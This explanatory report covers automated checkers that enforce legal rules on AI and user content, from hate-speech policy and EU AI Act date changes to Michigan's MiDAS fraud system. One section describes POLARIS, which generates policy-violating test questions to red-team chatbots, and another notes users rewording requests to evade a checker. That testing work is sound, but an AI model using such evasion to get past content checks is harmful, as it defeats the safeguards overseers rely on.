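A platform can rewrite its own rules to make them easier for a checker to apply, but it can't rewrite a statute. For example, it could replace "do not incite hatred" with "do not compare people to insects or vermin because of their religion", but a German court would still ask whether a post incites hatred.

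Platforms also choose whom their rules protect. The five policies that Luo and colleagues collected in December 2022 prohibit similar behaviour but list different groups. They commonly list race and sex but rarely list veteran status or serious disease, so an attack on veterans can break one platform's rules and not another's. The offences in the Canadian criminal code are narrower and more severe than those in the policies, such as promoting genocide or inciting hatred in public in a way likely to lead to a breach of the peace.

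The Digital Services Act limits this freedom somewhat. A platform has to publish its rules in clear language, tell users about significant changes, and enforce the rules with regard for freedom of expression. Within those limits, it can make a rule broader than the law so that one simple check covers most illegal posts.

That approach removes lawful speech along with the illegal, and it still misses illegal posts that the platform's rule doesn't cover. A policy that protects only groups, for example, wouldn't apply to an insult to one person's honour under section 185. When someone reports a post as illegal, the platform needs to judge it under both the law and its own policy. It should therefore record the two verdicts separately and tell the user which one led to the removal.

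### Over-removal and missed violations

Von Cossel's rates for GPT-4o make the choice concrete. Applied to the 868 posts, they come to approximately these numbers:

| Checker | Illegal posts caught | Illegal posts missed | Lawful posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 67 | 13 | 14 |
| Short prompt | 73 | 7 | 124 |
| Long prompt | 79 | 1 | 153 |

Replacing the tree with the short prompt would catch about 6 more illegal posts and flag about 110 more lawful ones. If the platform removes whatever the checker flags, that is a lot of lawful speech to lose for 6 illegal posts. If people review each flagged post first, the extra flags only add work, and missing a call for violence may be much worse than reading a hundred lawful posts. Illegal posts are rarer in ordinary traffic than in this set, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms. Checking only the posts that users report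 would lower that share if reported posts are illegal more often than others.

Von Cossel suggests screening all posts with a prompt, then using the tree to examine the posts the prompt flags. This saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch more illegal posts than the tree does alone, so at least 13 would still get through. A platform could instead remove posts that both methods flag and send those that only the prompt flags to human reviewers, who might catch some that the tree wrongly cleared.

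A platform's incentives favour removal. It risks liability if it leaves up a post it knows is illegal, while a wrongful removal usually leads at most to a complaint. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints discourage wrongful removal, but only if users object. Insults call for further restraint because German prosecutors usually act on sections 185 to 187 only when the victim asks them to, and a checker can't tell from the text whether the target of a crude joke minds.

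A company can tolerate more false alarms when checking a chatbot's output than when moderating people's posts, because a chatbot can often replace a blocked sentence with a milder one at once, while a person whose post is deleted loses something they wanted to say. The exception is a user who needs the offensive material itself, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda or a moderator asking whether a reported post is illegal. A checker that flags every mention of Holocaust denial would fail both. To serve these users, the checker has to distinguish quoting or explaining hatred from inciting it, and a test set can measure this only if it includes lawful quotations and explanations alongside the violations.

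## Keeping a deployed constraint correct

A checker that passes its tests at launch can still be wrong a year later. Some errors are in the rule from the start, and the first test set misses them. Others appear when the law or the model changes, or when the people reviewing the checker's verdicts stop reading closely.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rules omit a provision | A regulator or customer reports a breach that no rule covers | List every provision, with the rule that covers it or the reason for leaving it out |
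| A rule has lost an exception | Successful complaints pile up about one kind of lawful message | Restore the exception and add lawful test cases for it |
| The legislature amends the law | The rule cites a deleted paragraph or an old date | Follow official publications and give each rule a start and end date |
| A court reads the law differently | New decisions contradict the checker, though the statute is unchanged | Have a lawyer read new decisions and turn them into test cases |
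| The underlying model changes | Verdicts change on a fixed set of test cases | Rerun the set after every update and at regular intervals |
| Reviewers approve everything | They uphold almost every flag, often within seconds | Mix in cases where the checker's verdict is known to be wrong |

Omitted provisions are the hardest to notice, because a checker can't flag violations of a rule it doesn't have. If the Manchester retailer's rules leave out claims management, its chatbot can solicit compensation claims for months while the checker's precision and recall look excellent, since the test cases behind those figures won't cover a provision that everyone overlooked.

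A change in the underlying model may change the summary score, as it apparently did with GPT-5.4 on the insurance cases, but individual verdicts can also change while the score stays the same. If an update corrects ten wrong verdicts in a set of 200 and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. The company should therefore compare the old and new verdicts case by case.

Users change their behaviour too, and some reword their requests to get past the checker. A sudden fall in flags on one subject can be a sign of this. The original test set contains only the evasions that someone thought of before launch, so the company has to keep adding recent examples.

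### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that introduced the nudification ban, also changed when much of the AI Act takes effect.

| Provision | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
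| Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Nudification ban | None | 2 December 2026 |

A company that built its rules in early 2026 would have entered 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on recruitment systems, which was correct at the time. If nobody has updated the entry, the software has been enforcing those duties since August, 16 months early.

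The company had little time to react. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the political agreement to 7 May 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Until then the old dates still applied, so the safest course was to prepare a new version of the rules in May and switch to it on 27 July.

Changing every "2 August 2026" to "2 December 2027" would have caused a different error by switching off the notice that tells users they are talking to AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns against treating the change as a broad pause, and 2 August 2026 remains the Act's general start date.

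The start date also determines which systems the high-risk duties cover. Under the European Union's amended text, a system launched before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a private company launched a recruitment system in October 2026, rules that still used the old date would apply the duties from launch. Under the new date, the duties may never apply, because the system was on the market before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

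The Omnibus changed which products the high-risk duties cover, so correcting the dates in a constraint isn't enough. The amended definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a product is high-risk, excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as assisting users or optimising performance. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law.

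Few of the high-risk duties belong in an output check. The wrong date would therefore do more damage in a chatbot that advises companies on the AI Act, or in a program that stops a recruitment agent from rejecting applicants without a record of human oversight. A company may apply such a duty early, but then it is enforcing its own policy and shouldn't tell users that the law already requires it.

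### A record for each rule

Errors like these are much easier to find if each rule has a record of where it came from. For two rules based on the AI Act, the records might look like this:

| Field | Human oversight in recruitment | Nudification |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 14, for systems in Annex III | Article 5(1)(ba), with paragraphs 1a and 1b |
| Version | Consolidated text 02024R1689-20260727 | The same |
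| In force | From 2 December 2027, no end date | From 2 December 2026, no end date |
| Interpretation chosen | A recruiter must confirm each rejection | Block realistic nudes of anyone who might be real |
| Person responsible | A named employment lawyer | A named product lawyer |
| Next review | When the Commission publishes guidance | When the Commission finishes its guidelines |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the version number, which ends in the date of the text, 27 July 2026. The company should keep superseded versions. If a regulator asks in 2028 about an image from 1 December 2026, the company has to judge it by the law in force on that date, before the nudification ban started. The company's log should therefore record which versions of the rule and the model produced each verdict.

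The interpretation needs its own field because a court can change it while the statute stays the same. For example, the 2023 ruling that the GDPR's medical exception isn't enough on its own did not change the GDPR's text, so software that compares versions of the text would not have detected it. A lawyer who read the ruling could search the records for every rule built on the rejected reading, and the person responsible could then correct those rules.

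### Generating tests from the written policy

Whenever a rule changes, the company needs new test cases, and writing them by hand is slow. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents POLARIS, a system that generates test cases from the text of a policy.

A language model first splits each clause into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two, and translates each into formal logic. The software connects the people, objects and actions in these rules into a network and merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user". A model then adds plausible links that the policy doesn't mention. For a rule against compromising other people's privacy, it might link privacy to medical records, and medical records to unauthorised access. The software takes random walks through the network to produce chains of such links, and another model turns each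 chain into a realistic question for the chatbot being tested.

Lu and colleagues used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A batch of 28,660 questions took less than five hours and cost about $71. For all 13 policy sources in the results, POLARIS produced at least one violating question for every rule. Depending on the source, the existing test set AirBench covered 87.5 to 100 percent of the rules, and another, MaliciousInstruct, covered 37.5 to 91.3 percent.

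The 100 percent apparently counts only the rules that POLARIS extracted, so a clause that the first step missed would not lower the score. One question per rule is also a weak standard for a provision with several elements. Lu and colleagues used another model to check the translations into logic. It rated 92 percent of them correct on average, but only 78 percent for China's rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media.

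Lu and colleagues also measured how many questions in existing test sets had a POLARIS question with a similar meaning. By the loosest of three definitions of "similar", the figure was 93 percent for HarmBench, a general safety test, and 95 percent for SOS-Bench, which covers science. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the POLARIS questions instead of a smaller Llama model, the figures fell to 80 and 75 percent, though more of the questions were unlike any in the existing sets. By the strictest definition, the Llama model's questions matched only 9 percent of SOS-Bench.

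The link from each POLARIS question back to its rule may be more useful for maintenance than how much of the rules the questions cover. When a legislature amends a provision, the company can find and replace the tests that depend on it. But POLARIS generates only test cases that violate the rules, so the company also needs lawful cases, such as a share promotion from an authorised firm, to detect when the constraint has lost an exception.

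### When the rule and its tests share a mistake

Suppose a model writes a rule from section 21 but overlooks claims management, then writes tests for that rule. None of the tests mentions claims management, so the checker passes them all. If the model misreads "or" as "and", its tests will list the wrong verdict as correct, and a checker with the right rule would fail those tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads 10 out of 100 provisions. A separate test writer who also misreads 10, with unrelated mistakes, would misread only about one of the same provisions, so the tests could expose the other nine errors. If the model writes its own tests and repeats eight of its ten misreadings, the tests could expose only two. Models do sometimes repeat their mistakes this often, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the spacecraft cases.

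Having a different model write the tests helps only if it makes different mistakes, and some models produce very similar judgments, as GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini do on the AI Act. It is safer to take the correct answers from court decisions, or from a lawyer who works from the statute without seeing the rule.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Software was enforcing legal errors on a large scale well before companies used language models for this work. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described an automated process in which the software flagged a claim, sent a questionnaire, decided whether there was fraud, issued a notice and began collecting money. According to a federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, reproduced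 on FindLaw, failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

The agency stopped deciding fraud by computer in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
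|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people. The true number is probably higher. The agency reversed 43,928 findings, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* by SBAM, the state's small business association. That leaves 18,856 findings upheld among 49,910 people, so at least 31,000 people had every finding against them reversed.

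In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers treated overpayment and intent as separate elements. MiDAS in effect dropped the intent element, because it could infer intent from an unanswered questionnaire.

The agency also miscalculated weekly income by averaging the wages employers reported each quarter over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 over January and February, lost her job, and claimed benefits in March. Her wages average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden income in March, when she earned nothing.

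Staff did not reliably catch this error. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff had played some part and reversed 6,872 of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of those reversals to the averaging. Even a careful reviewer will reach the same wrong result as the computer if they apply the same wrong method.

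Reviewers' opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Colorado in which a language model suggested questions for staff to ask people claiming unemployment benefits. The staff rated the tool highly, but they worked no better or faster than a control group without it. A company can similarly test whether its reviewers are judging independently by hiding the checker's verdict from a randomly chosen group of them. If that group upholds only half of the flags while the others uphold 98 percent, the others are probably just following the checker.

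### Notice, reasons and appeal

People appealed only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent, yet the agency later reversed 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed. A company therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its checker is right.

People can't object to a decision they don't know about. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that MiDAS sent its questionnaires to a mailbox on the benefits website that people may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. A notice should reach people through a channel they use, include the system's decision, and give them a realistic deadline for replying.

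The person also needs reasons specific enough to respond to. The district court found that the questionnaires did not describe the alleged wrongdoing specifically. The notice should name the rule, the facts behind the decision and the source of those facts. If the woman in the example had read "We calculated $500 a week from your employer's quarterly total", she could have spotted the mistake at once.

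An appeal should also suspend the penalty. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It declared its findings void in September 2015 and later returned the money. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement under which it delays collection during an appeal and sends fraud decisions by post as well as e-mail. Whoever hears the appeal should see the underlying facts as well as the checker's verdict, and should have the power to reverse that verdict.

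The two courts did not settle how much of this the law requires. The Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that Bauserman and others could seek damages for the alleged violation of their rights. The federal appeals court found two of the agency's supervisors immune without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional.

How much notice and opportunity to object people need depends on the harm. When the retailer's chatbot withholds a sentence about shares, a one-line notice and a button for objecting are probably enough. When an insurer's checker blocks a payment as suspected fraud, the customer needs full notice, reasons and an appeal. Detailed reasons could help people evade the check, but the insurer can usually disclose the rule and the facts without explaining how it detects fraud.

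A successful appeal should also lead to a correction of the rule. The averaging error affected thousands of people in Michigan, and correcting one person's case did nothing for the rest. A company that logs which version of the rule produced each verdict can find the other cases with the same error and reopen them without waiting for complaints.
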